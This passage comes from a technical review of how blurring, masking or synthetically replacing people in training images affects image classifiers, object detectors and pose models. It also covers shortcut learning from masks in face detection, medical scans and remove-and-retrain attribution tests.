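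More lenient scoring removes only some of these swings. If "missile" and "projectile" count as the same answer, switching between them doesn't affect accuracy. But "Eskimo dog" is an acceptable answer for a husky, while "husky" may be wrong for an Eskimo dog. Scoring this way would remove most of the huskies' gain but keep the Eskimo dogs' loss, making blurring look more harmful than it is. Top-5 accuracy is therefore the safer measure for single categories.

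### Using face-blurred pretraining for other tasks

Many people use networks trained on ImageNet for tasks other than recognizing its 1,000 categories. They fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. If blurring damaged the general visual features that the network learns from ImageNet, it would also harm performance on these other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning networks on four datasets of unblurred images.

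The effect was close to zero on three of the datasets. A ResNet-34 reached 96.9% on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on clean images, 97.0% after pretraining on blurred images and 97.1% after pretraining on images with grey boxes. On SUN, which has 397 scene classes, it scored 57.8%, 57.9% and 57.8%, in the same order. An object detector built on ResNet-50 had an average precision of 79.4, 79.3 and 79.4 on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, and its score did not fall even for the class "person".

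The smaller ShuffleNet was an exception. On SUN, its accuracy dropped from 51.2% after clean pretraining to 50.4% with blur and 49.3% with grey boxes. All three are still far above the 33.8% it reached without pretraining.

The fourth dataset, CelebA, consists of portraits of celebrities, and the task is to recognise attributes such as a smile or eyeglasses. Yang and colleagues used only 5,000 training images, because with the full dataset pretraining makes little difference. The results varied widely between networks:

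| Network | No pretraining | Clean | Blurred | Grey boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.8 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| ShuffleNet | 36.5 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 42.8 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| VGG11 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

(The scores are average precision, averaged over the attributes.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that blurred pretraining is competitive even here, perhaps because the network learns general features such as edges during pretraining and learns about faces during fine-tuning. But the ResNet-50 result is strange, because that network did worse after clean pretraining than with no pretraining at all. Across all eight networks, the average is 53.1 after clean pretraining and 53.6 after blurred pretraining. Without ResNet-50, clean pretraining is ahead, with an average of 54.6 against 54.0. For tasks about faces,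 the evidence is too uneven to rule out a loss of a few points for some networks.

In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced the face-blurred version of the dataset. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020), which tests how well pretrained networks cope with new categories, then repeated its ImageNet evaluation on the blurred images for future reference. Readers comparing ImageNet scores that differ by half a point now need to know which version each paper used.

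### Meta's repeat with four operators

In December 2025, Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta published a similar comparison of four obfuscation operators. They located faces with an automatic detector instead of crowdworkers and trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet. They also trained MetaCLIP, a vision-language model, from scratch on 2.1 billion image-caption pairs. Such a model learns to match images with text. It can then classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training on labelled examples for the task, by choosing the label whose text fits best.

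The zero-shot tests used clean images from four datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. The first row below gives top-1 accuracy without obfuscation, and the other rows give the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Operator | ResNet-50: ImageNet | MetaCLIP: ImageNet | MetaCLIP: CIFAR-10 | MetaCLIP: CIFAR-100 | MetaCLIP: GTSRB |
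|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.85% | 64.83% | 92.10% | 72.75% | 35.52% |
| Gaussian blur | −0.87 | −0.48 | −1.13 | −2.11 | +3.46 |
| pixelation (1 × 1) | −0.49 | 0.00 | +0.80 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| DP-Pix (4 × 4) | −0.52 | −0.16 | +0.89 | −0.99 | +1.78 |
| black box | −0.76 | −0.45 | −0.36 | −0.80 | −2.58 |

On ImageNet, both models lost less than a percentage point of accuracy with every operator, which agrees with the earlier study. The ranking of the operators is much less certain. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' classification results, blurring loses the most accuracy on ImageNet for both models, and also on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It loses the least only on the traffic signs. They nevertheless write that blurring preserves the most accuracy and black boxes the least, with pixelation and DP-Pix in between.

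Information loss cannot explain why networks do worse with blurred faces than with 1 × 1 pixelation. A blurred face keeps roughly the same average colour as a pixelated one, plus some of the shading, so the best possible classifier should do at least about as well with blur. Either the networks have more trouble learning from blurred faces, or the difference is due to chance.

The traffic signs suggest that chance plays a large part. There is no obvious reason why blurring faces in web photographs should make a model 3.46 points better at recognising German road signs, or why black boxes should make it 2.58 points worse. If differences of this size can arise for no evident reason, the loss of 2.11 points on CIFAR-100 is equally hard to interpret. Mahloujifar and colleagues give a single score for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. ("Measuring the drop with labels and estimating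 it without them" explains how to judge such small differences.)

Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta used the same blurring method and architecture (ResNet-50) as the earlier study, but their model lost 0.87 points of accuracy, compared with 0.4 in the earlier study. The detectors and training procedures differed, and Mahloujifar and colleagues do not specify whether they also blurred the test images for this experiment. If they tested on clean images, that would explain only part of the gap, since the earlier ResNet-50 lost 0.6 points on clean images.

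### Pretraining on web images

*DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for building image-caption datasets, had already tested face blurring on web data. It selected training images with two filters and, for each filter, compared CLIP models (the same general type as MetaCLIP) trained with and without face blurring. With the first filter, blurring lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 20.9% to 19.6%. With the second, which gave better models, accuracy fell from 28.7% to 28.2%. The average score over a broad set of tasks fell by 0.3 points in both cases.

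*DataComp* calls the effect negligible, which is fair for the average. The 1.3-point drop on ImageNet is larger, at about 6% of a low starting score, but neither result has error estimates. The *DataComp* models were small and briefly trained by current standards. MetaCLIP processed 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, compared with 128 million at this scale of *DataComp*, and lost 0.48 points on ImageNet with the same blurring method.

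The *DataComp* download tool blurs faces by default, so models trained on the dataset normally learn from blurred faces. The team warns that this could do more harm to generative models, which may have to produce faces. Some faces remain unblurred because the detector found every visible face in only about 91% of the images that had any.

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels or captions. *DINOv2* (2023), one of the best known, drew its training data partly from a pool of 1.2 billion web images in which its developers had blurred identifiable faces. This pretraining produced a strong general-purpose model, but measuring how much accuracy the blurring took away would require an otherwise identical model trained on clear faces. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) later experimented with DINOv2 on CelebA and found that the version adapted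 only to blurred faces did best on the classification task.

### Replacing faces, and editing more than faces

Realistic replacement also appears to reduce accuracy only slightly when it is limited to people. In *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on anonymised images from Caltech101 (pictures of objects) and MIT Indoor67 (67 kinds of indoor scene), then tested them on the originals. They made the replacements with DeepPrivacy2 and a similar tool, FaceAnonSimple.

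| Training images | Caltech101 | MIT Indoor67 |
|---|---|---|
| original | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 94.6% | 84.0% |
| FaceAnonSimple | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| Unsafe2Safe with FlowEdit, five variants | 92.9–94.8% | 77.1–80.7% |

The last row shows Dinh and Jin's own method, which hides more than people. A vision-language model identifies anything private in the picture, including documents, posters and other readable text, and an image editor called FlowEdit then rewrites the scene. The five variants give the editor different text instructions. On Caltech101, they lose at most 1.4 points of accuracy, and some gain slightly. On the indoor scenes, all five lose between 3 and 7 points. Furniture, signs and objects show what kind of room it is, so altering them can remove or distort information the classifier needs, whereas a bookshop is still recognisable after a customer's face is replaced.

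## Object detection when the hidden region is the object

A classifier can recognise a bookshop without seeing any of the customers, but a person detector has to find each one, so hiding people removes the evidence it needs most. The detector also has to draw an accurate box around each person. It may infer from a pavement that a pedestrian is nearby, but not where the pedestrian's head and feet are.

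The loss also lowers the average score more than it would across ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, has only eight object classes, so a collapse in accuracy on "person" removes up to an eighth of the total score.

Two tasks related to detection have the same problem. In instance segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to each object, and the scorer computes IoU from those pixels instead of from boxes. In pose estimation, a model locates keypoints such as eyes, elbows and knees. Keypoint AP works like box AP, except that a match depends on how close the predicted keypoints are to the labelled ones.

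### Hidden faces and hidden bodies

Hukkelås and Lindseth measured the loss on Cityscapes, on a second driving dataset called BDD100K, and on COCO. They hid either the faces or the entire bodies of people in the training images and tested on the original images. For the two driving datasets they trained Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation model, and for COCO they trained a version that predicts keypoints. Both used a ResNet-50 to extract features. The datasets differ greatly in how many people show their faces:

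| Training set | Images | People | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 17,919 | 4,456 (25%) |
| BDD100K | about 7,000 | 9,954 | 687 (7%) |
| COCO | 118,287 | 149,813 | 95,295 (64%) |

The results below are averages of three training runs. The first three score columns show AP for the "person" class, and the last shows keypoint AP.

| Hidden in training | Operator | Cityscapes | BDD100K | COCO, boxes | COCO, keypoints |
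|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 35.0 | 32.0 | 55.7 | 65.2 |
| faces | blur | 34.9 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| faces | masking-out | 34.9 | 31.4 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| faces | realistic replacement | 35.0 | 31.6 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| bodies | blur | 2.1 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| bodies | masking-out | 0.7 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| bodies | realistic replacement | 20.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 15.6 |

Hiding faces made almost no difference on the street scenes. Most people in them are far from the camera and cover less than 1% of the image, and many face away. Hukkelås and Lindseth report no significant effect on either driving dataset, which is clearly right for Cityscapes. On BDD100K, however, person AP fell slightly with all three operators. The fall with masking-out was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.1, so a small loss seems more likely than none.

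Hiding bodies in the training images made the detectors nearly useless for finding people. Masking-out turns the labelled pedestrians into flat grey silhouettes. A network can learn to find these, but the test images don't contain any, so the entire loss is mismatch loss.

On Cityscapes, masking out bodies made the detector stop finding pedestrians, but overall AP fell only 15%, from 36.7 to 31.2. Overall AP is an average over all classes, so it understates the loss on pedestrians.

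People remain much easier to detect when the detector is trained and tested on images obfuscated in the same way. For each of 11 privacy methods, Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025), in *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, trained a detector on about 7,000 photographs altered by that method and tested it on images altered the same way. Blurring, pixelating or masking people lowered the detection score for humans only moderately, and replacing them with synthetic people or flat cartoon avatars barely changed it. The study used a different score (F1, which combines precision and recall at a single confidence setting) and took the "correct" labels from a pre-trained detector, so its figures are not directly comparable with the table. Still, the contrast with an AP of 0.7 fits the explanation that most of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test images.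 A silhouette may even make a person easier to find, as the section "When the obfuscation itself predicts the label" discusses.

### Why hidden faces matter on COCO

On COCO, hiding only faces lowered keypoint AP by 11.7 points with blurring and 13.2 with masking-out, partly because some of the keypoints are on the face. Box AP also fell, by 5.4 and 5.8 points, although a person's box doesn't depend on the exact position of the eyes. Hukkelås and Lindseth think that the network learns to associate blurred or grey patches with people, and then does worse on clean images, which lack this cue.

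They attribute the difference between COCO and the street scenes mainly to the photographs, because people in COCO are often close to the camera and facing it. To check this, they trained an instance segmentation model on COCO with masked-out faces. Its box AP fell by 6.7% of its original value, compared with 10.4% for the keypoint model. The photographs therefore explain much of the loss, but the task also matters.

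Realistic synthetic faces recovered more than half of the loss from blurring. Keypoint AP was 4.6 points below the original, compared with 11.7 for blurring, and box AP was 1.4 points below, compared with 5.4. Part of the remaining loss probably arises because the generator has no information about where the original eyes and nose were. The synthetic eyes may lie a few pixels from the labelled ones, which would train the pose model on slightly wrong positions.

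Resolution is another possible cause. The generator produces faces of 128 by 128 pixels, and 14,688 faces in the dataset were larger than that, so the software had to stretch their synthetic replacements. Using a 256 by 256 generator for these faces raised keypoint AP from 60.6 to 60.8. Hukkelås and Lindseth take this as support for their explanation, but the gain is no larger than the standard error.

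### The limits of synthetic bodies

Person AP on Cityscapes was 0.7 with masking-out and 20.3 with realistic replacement, still far below 35.0. Bodies are harder to synthesise than faces, and the results often contain visible faults. The generator also works on a crop around each person, so it may insert a brightly lit pedestrian into a dark street.

Hukkelås and Lindseth tried two corrections for this mismatch with the scene. Histogram matching shifts the colours of the synthetic crop until their distribution matches that of the original crop. It raised person AP from 20.3 to 21.3 but sometimes produced ugly artefacts. The other correction adjusts the generator's internal input in up to 100 small steps, until the synthetic person's brightness and colour saturation are close to those of the original. It gave a person AP of 21.5. Both methods use the colours of the original crop, including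 the person's clothes, so they probably reduce privacy slightly while raising AP by about one point.

The variety of the synthetic people mattered about as much. A generator can produce more varied people, but their quality is lower. Person AP was 18.6 with full variety and 20.3 with the default setting, which keeps samples close to one of 512 typical examples.

The losses were larger on BDD100K, where person AP reached only 12.8. The full-body generator requires each person's pose, and the pose estimator found keypoints for 85.5% of people in BDD100K, compared with 95.8% in Cityscapes. BDD100K also has lower resolution. About 36% of its person crops cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 24% in Cityscapes. The generator is designed for 288 by 160. When Hukkelås and Lindseth left these small figures unaltered, person AP rose to 19.9 on BDD100K and 23.4 on Cityscapes. This suggests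 that badly generated small figures harm the detector, but leaving them unaltered also put real people back into the training set, which would itself help.

Newer generators have not clearly solved the problem. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026), in *StablePrivacy*, replaced whole bodies in video using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Their system keeps each person's pose and refers back to the previous frame, so that a synthetic pedestrian does not change clothes from one frame to the next. They trained a model that outlines and tracks objects on the altered videos and tested it on the originals:

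| Training videos | Person AP | AP over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| original | 44.2 | 28.2 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion, each frame separately | 32.0 | 29.9 |
| StablePrivacy | 34.8 | 27.3 |

Person AP fell by 9.4 points with StablePrivacy and 9.8 points with DeepPrivacy2, the system from the 2023 experiments. The 0.4-point difference is hard to interpret because the crude frame-by-frame method scores higher than the original videos when averaged over all classes. That average is also a poor measure of the harm, since only 647 of the 3,471 training videos contain people.

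Bharadwaj and colleagues found that smooth video made little difference to this task. Sharper images do not guarantee higher accuracy either. In an action recognition test, a newer generator produced sharper frames than StablePrivacy, but a classifier trained on them reached only 32.4% accuracy, against 35.5% for one trained on StablePrivacy's frames.

### Smaller losses from hidden faces in later studies

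In 2025, Mahloujifar and colleagues found much smaller losses on COCO. They trained Mask R-CNN on all the object classes, and a second model on dense pose estimation, which matches each pixel of a person to a point on a standard body surface. The table compares their losses with the earlier ones, in points of AP.

| Study and score | Blur | Masking-out |
|---|---|---|
| Hukkelås and Lindseth: person boxes | 5.4 | 5.8 |
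| Hukkelås and Lindseth: keypoints | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues: boxes, all classes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues: outlines, all classes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues: person boxes, pose model | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues: dense pose | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Pixelation and DP-Pix gave similar results, with losses of 0.6 to 0.8 points for boxes over all classes and 2.1 to 2.3 for dense pose.

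Averaging over classes explains some of the gap. COCO has 80 object classes, so a 5-point loss on "person" alone would lower the average by only 0.06 points. The 0.9-point loss therefore looks surprisingly large. It must come mostly from other classes or from chance variation between training runs, which Mahloujifar and colleagues again did not measure.

The dense pose model detects only people, so averaging cannot explain its results. With masking-out, its boxes lost 1.2 points, about a fifth of the earlier loss of 5.8. The two losses come from different tasks, but both tasks require a model to find people and analyze their bodies.

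The methods of hiding faces also differ. Only Mahloujifar and colleagues softened the border of the blur, which leaves a less obvious artefact for a network to learn. But their black rectangles had hard edges and reduced performance hardly more than blur did, so the border cannot be the main reason for the difference in results. The two teams also used different face detectors, and any faces a detector missed would have stayed visible, giving the network examples of real faces.

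The test images are a likelier explanation. The 2023 experiments tested on clean images, but Mahloujifar and colleagues do not say whether their COCO test images were clean. If they hid the faces in those too, there would be no loss from a mismatch between training and test images. Their results therefore do not show that the earlier losses were exaggerated, and a company that plans to use a COCO-trained pose model with ordinary cameras should take the larger figures seriously.

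On street scenes, newer detectors agree with the earlier finding that hidden faces hardly matter. Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *R-LiViT*, recorded 2,400 images at three German intersections with a camera 4.5 metres above the ground. They blurred 5,122 faces, number plates and other identifying marks by hand. They then fine-tuned three detectors on either the original or the blurred images and tested them on originals, with three runs each:

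| Detector | Person AP, original training images | Person AP, blurred training images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.65 ± 0.12 | 37.55 ± 0.08 |
| YOLOv8 | 34.59 ± 0.17 | 34.67 ± 0.20 |
| RT-DETR | 31.88 ± 0.99 | 31.29 ± 0.21 |

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLOv8 predicts all its boxes in a single pass, and RT-DETR is a transformer. None of them shows a significant loss. For RT-DETR, however, the original runs vary so much that a loss of half a point could go unnoticed.

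These conditions are favourable because there are nearly nine people per image but only about two blurred regions, and most objects are small. The detectors had also already learned from COCO what people look like. A detector trained from scratch on close-up photographs would have neither advantage.

### Riders, bicycles and handbags

Hiding people can also make a detector worse at finding other things. On Cityscapes, masking out bodies lowered AP by an average of 5.5 points across eight classes, or 44 points in total. The "person" class lost 34.3 of these points, so the other seven lost about 1.4 each on average. With realistic replacement, the same calculation gives an average loss of about 0.3 points for those seven classes.

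Hukkelås and Lindseth retrained the model without "person" as a class. Hiding bodies did not affect the detection of buses, cars, motorcycles, trains or trucks, but it reduced the scores for riders and bicycles. They think overlap is the cause, for example when a grey silhouette covers part of a bicycle.

The lower score for riders has another possible explanation. The team hid only figures labelled as a person or pedestrian, and Cityscapes labels riders separately, so riders were among the few people still clearly visible in the training images. A detector trained on these images could mistake pedestrians in the clean test images for riders, and the false alarms would lower the score for riders even without any overlap.

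Replacing a person in an image can also remove objects they are using or wearing. *Computer Vision with Anonymized Data* (Weiss, Bonenberger and Schneider, 2025) shows a tennis player whose ball and wristband disappear when DeepPrivacy2 replaces the body. If the label "sports ball" stays in the dataset, a detector learns to find a ball where there is none. If the test images are altered too and keep their labels, the detector's score also drops when it correctly detects no ball.

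Ertan, Sahu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Beyond Anonymization* by correcting the labels. A segmentation model outlines each person in COCO, and an image generator replaces the person with synthetic background. A detector then checks every object whose box overlapped the painted area, and the software deletes the labels of objects the detector can no longer find. With the Kandinsky generator, this deleted 18% of the labels for objects other than people.

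Two detectors were trained from scratch and tested on the original validation images. The AP of RT-DETRv2, a transformer, fell from 48.0 to 42.0 when Kandinsky was used to obfuscate people in the training images. "Person" is only one of the 80 classes, so even a complete failure to detect people could lower the average by at most 1.25 points. Most of the 6-point loss must therefore come from other classes.

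The alternative is to discard every image that contains a person, which is 54% of the dataset. This lowered AP to 35.6, so removing people from the images preserved more accuracy. Ertan and colleagues call discarding images the worst strategy, but it was the only one that removed everyone. Kandinsky removed about 80% of the people and Stable Diffusion only 59%, so Stable Diffusion's higher AP of 44.1 may be partly due to the people it failed to remove.

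The losses for single classes depend on how closely an object is tied to a person:

| Class | Original | People removed | Images with people discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| handbag | 19.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| backpack | 19.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| remote control | 39.7 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
| motorcycle | 53.1 | 42.1 | 28.5 |
| bicycle | 34.9 | 30.3 | 21.5 |
| car | 48.3 | 47.1 | 41.0 |
| bus | 72.2 | 70.7 | 65.8 |

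(The scores are the AP of RT-DETRv2, and the removal used Kandinsky.)

Handbags lost 71% of their AP, because people usually carry them and the generator often erases the bag along with the person. The handbags left in the training images are more likely to be on a table or a shelf, while the test images still show them on people's shoulders. Buses lost only 2%, because they are large and rarely hidden behind a person.

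Motorcycle detection fell 11 points on COCO but was unaffected on Cityscapes, probably because the two datasets label riders differently. COCO labels a motorcyclist as a person, so removing people also removes the rider and perhaps part of the motorcycle. In Cityscapes, riders are a separate class, which was not removed.

Abdulaziz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered people without removing them. Detection of bicycles and motorcycles worsened most, since riders often cover them. Aeroplanes, buses and traffic lights scored higher than with the original images. The researchers suggest that the network learns more from photographs without people because these keep their detail while the others lose it. They did not test this explanation separately, and labels from a pre-trained detector could also distort the comparison.

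### Do larger models lose less?

A larger network might be less affected by obfuscation because it can learn more varied features, or more affected because it can learn the artefacts more precisely. The evidence is mixed. Hukkelås and Lindseth compared ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers on realistically altered images. The deeper networks lost a larger share of their original AP with synthetic faces on COCO, but there was no clear pattern with synthetic bodies on Cityscapes.

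Two other studies, which Weiss and colleagues summarise, found instead that larger networks lost less accuracy. Zhou and Beyerer (2022) found this when they hid faces in Cityscapes and trained networks to assign a class to every pixel. Lee and You (2024) reported the same for conventional obfuscation, such as blurring, on COCO.

These results may not conflict, because the experiments differ in task, operator and network type. Weiss and colleagues point out that the 2023 experiments covered only ResNet and R-CNN models, so YOLO detectors might behave differently. The ImageNet results, in which better networks lost at least as much accuracy as weaker ones, don't settle the matter either.

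Findings also differ on which type of network is more robust. Lee and You found convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, more robust than transformers. The results of Ertan and colleagues, who tested ten ways of removing people or discarding images, point the other way. Although each figure comes from a single training run, the convolutional YOLOv9 lost more AP than the transformer RT-DETRv2 in all ten. With Kandinsky, for example, YOLOv9 lost 8.0 points and RT-DETRv2 lost 6.0. Transformers may cope better with missing people and convolutional networks with blurred ones, but nobody has compared the two under otherwise equal conditions.

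For someone choosing a detector, the remaining score matters more than the size of the loss. YOLOv9 started at 51.4 and RT-DETRv2 at 48.0, and YOLOv9 was still ahead in all ten cases.

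## When the obfuscation itself predicts the label

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold in use. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding such cues, mentions a medical imaging example in which networks recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. Obfuscation can create a shortcut cue whenever one class is masked more often than another, because the network can then learn to use the mask to predict the class.

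### The grey-patch rule

Suppose a classifier must decide whether an image contains a person, and half the images do. The publisher paints a grey patch over every person. A rule that predicts "person" only when there is a grey patch is right on every image in the obfuscated dataset. Clean images have no patches, so on these the rule always predicts "no person" and is right half the time.

The publisher can weaken the cue by leaving some people visible, or by painting patches of the same size and shape on random background in pictures without people. If a share m of the people are hidden and a share b of the other pictures get a patch, the rule's accuracy on obfuscated images is

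½ × m + ½ × (1 − b)

This is 50% when m = b, because the patch is then equally common in both classes. The table assumes that the rest of the image gives no information about the class and that the network learns the best rule available.

| People hidden | Other pictures with a patch | Patch rule, obfuscated images | Best rule, obfuscated images | Best rule, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
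| 80% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 100% |

Background patches alone (third row) don't help on clean images, because the network still never sees a person. Leaving a fifth of the people visible (second row) is in principle enough for the network to learn what people look like, but the patch rule gets 90% of the training images right, so only the remaining 10% push the network to learn it. In the last row, patches no longer predict the label, and the network scores 60% on obfuscated images and 100% on clean ones. A publisher who tested only on obfuscated images would prefer the first dataset, even though a network trained on it is useless for ordinary cameras.

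A mask can predict the label without introducing a new correlation. Most volleyball pictures in ImageNet contain a face, so a blurred patch is evidence of volleyball, just as the clear face was. The best possible classifier gains nothing from such a mask unless annotators used the label to decide what to hide. A real network may still gain, since identical grey patches are easier to learn than varied human faces.

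### Detectors that find the blur instead of the face

Face detection gives the clearest evidence of this shortcut. *DartBlur* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trained face detectors on WIDER FACE, which has about 16,000 images and 199,000 labelled faces. It scored them against the predictions that a detector trained on clean images made on clean test images, so the AP scores below measure agreement with that detector. The "Block" obfuscation fills each face box with its average colour.

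| Operator | Trained clean, tested obfuscated | Trained and tested obfuscated | Trained obfuscated, tested clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| block | 19.2 | 77.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 83.1 | 84.0 | 2.0 |
| pixelation | 46.4 | 80.1 | 7.6 |
| DartBlur | 96.8 | 84.7 | 47.2 |

A detector trained on images with blocked faces finds most blocked faces, although no part of the face is visible. It must depend on the blocks themselves rather than the bodies below them, because it scores 0.1 on the clean images, which show the same bodies. The effect varies between datasets. On CrowdHuman, which has about 23 people per image, a detector trained on blurred faces scored 57.5 on blurred test images and still reached 36.7 on clean ones.

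Jiang and colleagues propose DartBlur as a remedy. A neural network adds faint texture to the blurred face, mostly around the eyes and mouth. Its training rewards output that looks like ordinary blur, that existing detectors still detect as a face, and that can train a new detector to find clean faces. This raised the score on clean images from 2.0 to 47.2, still less than half of full agreement. In a survey of 95 people, 98.5% agreed that the method had protected private information, although human judgement is weak evidence about what face-recognition software could do.

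### Outlines in medical scans

Skull-stripping blacks out everything in a head scan except the brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using 1,980 scans. Skull-stripping raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%, even though it removes information. They then reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which erased the texture of the brain tissue. Accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the brightness threshold. Maps of the networks' most influential pixels highlighted the edge of the brain.

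Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the outline created by the mask. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline is partly real evidence of the disease. Unmasked scans of the whole head also reached 78.0% when converted to black and white at one threshold. Skull-stripping therefore seems to have made an existing clue easier to learn, with the risk that the network doesn't use signs more specific to the disease.

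In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the lung outline from that of the rest of the image. They trained networks on five versions of chest X-rays: the complete image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and versions of the last two in which a rectangle replaced the exact lung outline. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs but not their overall size. They evaluated the networks by AUC, the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

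For effusion (fluid around the lungs), every network scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on test images masked like its training images, even when a rectangle hid the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.72. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. The networks must therefore have used clues elsewhere in the image, and the outline of the mask cannot be the main one, so high accuracy after masking does not by itself prove that the mask reveals the label.

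The same team found a stronger effect of mask size in photographs of the retina. They trained a network to recognise glaucoma from cut-outs of the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma. When they slightly enlarged the cut-outs for only one class, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. A perfect score after such a small change suggests that the network relied on size, although the larger cut-outs also show a little more of the surrounding retina.

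### The remove-and-retrain test

Mask leakage has received the closest analysis in research on feature importance, where a standard test consists of masking and retraining. A feature-importance method scores each pixel by its contribution to a network's prediction. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to check such scores:

1. Train a network and calculate the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
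2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and test it on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares, up to 90%. The faster accuracy falls, the better the method's ranking.

The ROAR paper used artificial data to show why retraining is needed. Only 4 of the 16 inputs were informative, and the paper deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed in that order, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone. When ROAR was applied to real photographs, most of the importance methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

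ROAR assumes that the retrained network learns only from the pixels that remain. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, argue that it can also learn from the shape of the deleted region. Suppose the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good importance method marks the object's pixels, and deleting them leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can predict the class from the hole, so accuracy does not fall and ROAR ranks the good method as a bad one.

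They express the problem in terms of mutual information, where C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image:

```
I(x′; C)  =  I(x′; C | M)  +  I(M; C)  −  I(M; C | x′)
```

The left side is everything the altered image reveals about the class, which limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the image adds once the mask is known, the second is what the mask reveals on its own, and the third is what the mask would add to the altered image. If all deleted pixels have one recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

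In the first row of the grey-patch table, the image completely determines the class (1 bit), and all of that information comes from the mask. In the last row, the mask provides no information, and the 20% of images without a patch contribute 0.2 bits.

Rong and colleagues tested both parts of the objection on CIFAR-10. A network given only the masks, without pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy with one importance method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A second network, which had to identify the replaced pixels, made almost no errors when they were filled with a constant colour. The random deletions in the ImageNet experiment described earlier do not have this problem, because their masks are independent of the class.

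One remedy is to make the mask hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 60, 60, 90 and 90 and the diagonal ones are 60, 60, 120 and 120, the new value is 300/6 + 360/12 = 80. When missing pixels are next to each other, their averages depend on each other, so their equations are solved together. Adding a little random noise stops the network from recognising exact averages.

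When deleted pixels were filled with a constant colour, deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight importance methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining nearly agree, so retraining was largely unnecessary, and skipping it cut the computing time by about 99%. The filling is less promising for privacy, because across an entire face it would produce a smooth patch much like heavy blur, which a network could probably learn to spot.

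*F-Fidelity* (2024) avoids the leak differently, by fine-tuning the network on random masks that don't depend on the importance scores. The network adapts to missing pixels without learning any link between masks and classes.

Leakage keeps accuracy too high, but a single solid mask can push it too low, as with the bird photographs described earlier. Song and colleagues blurred the importance scores before choosing which pixels to delete, so the deleted pixels clumped together. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, the test that Rong and colleagues built on their new method of filling in deleted pixels.

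### Blank regions as evidence for a class

A network can treat a mask as evidence for a label even if its training images had no masks. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* blacked out random 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet pictures and gave them to a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which scattered black squares resemble. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original object.

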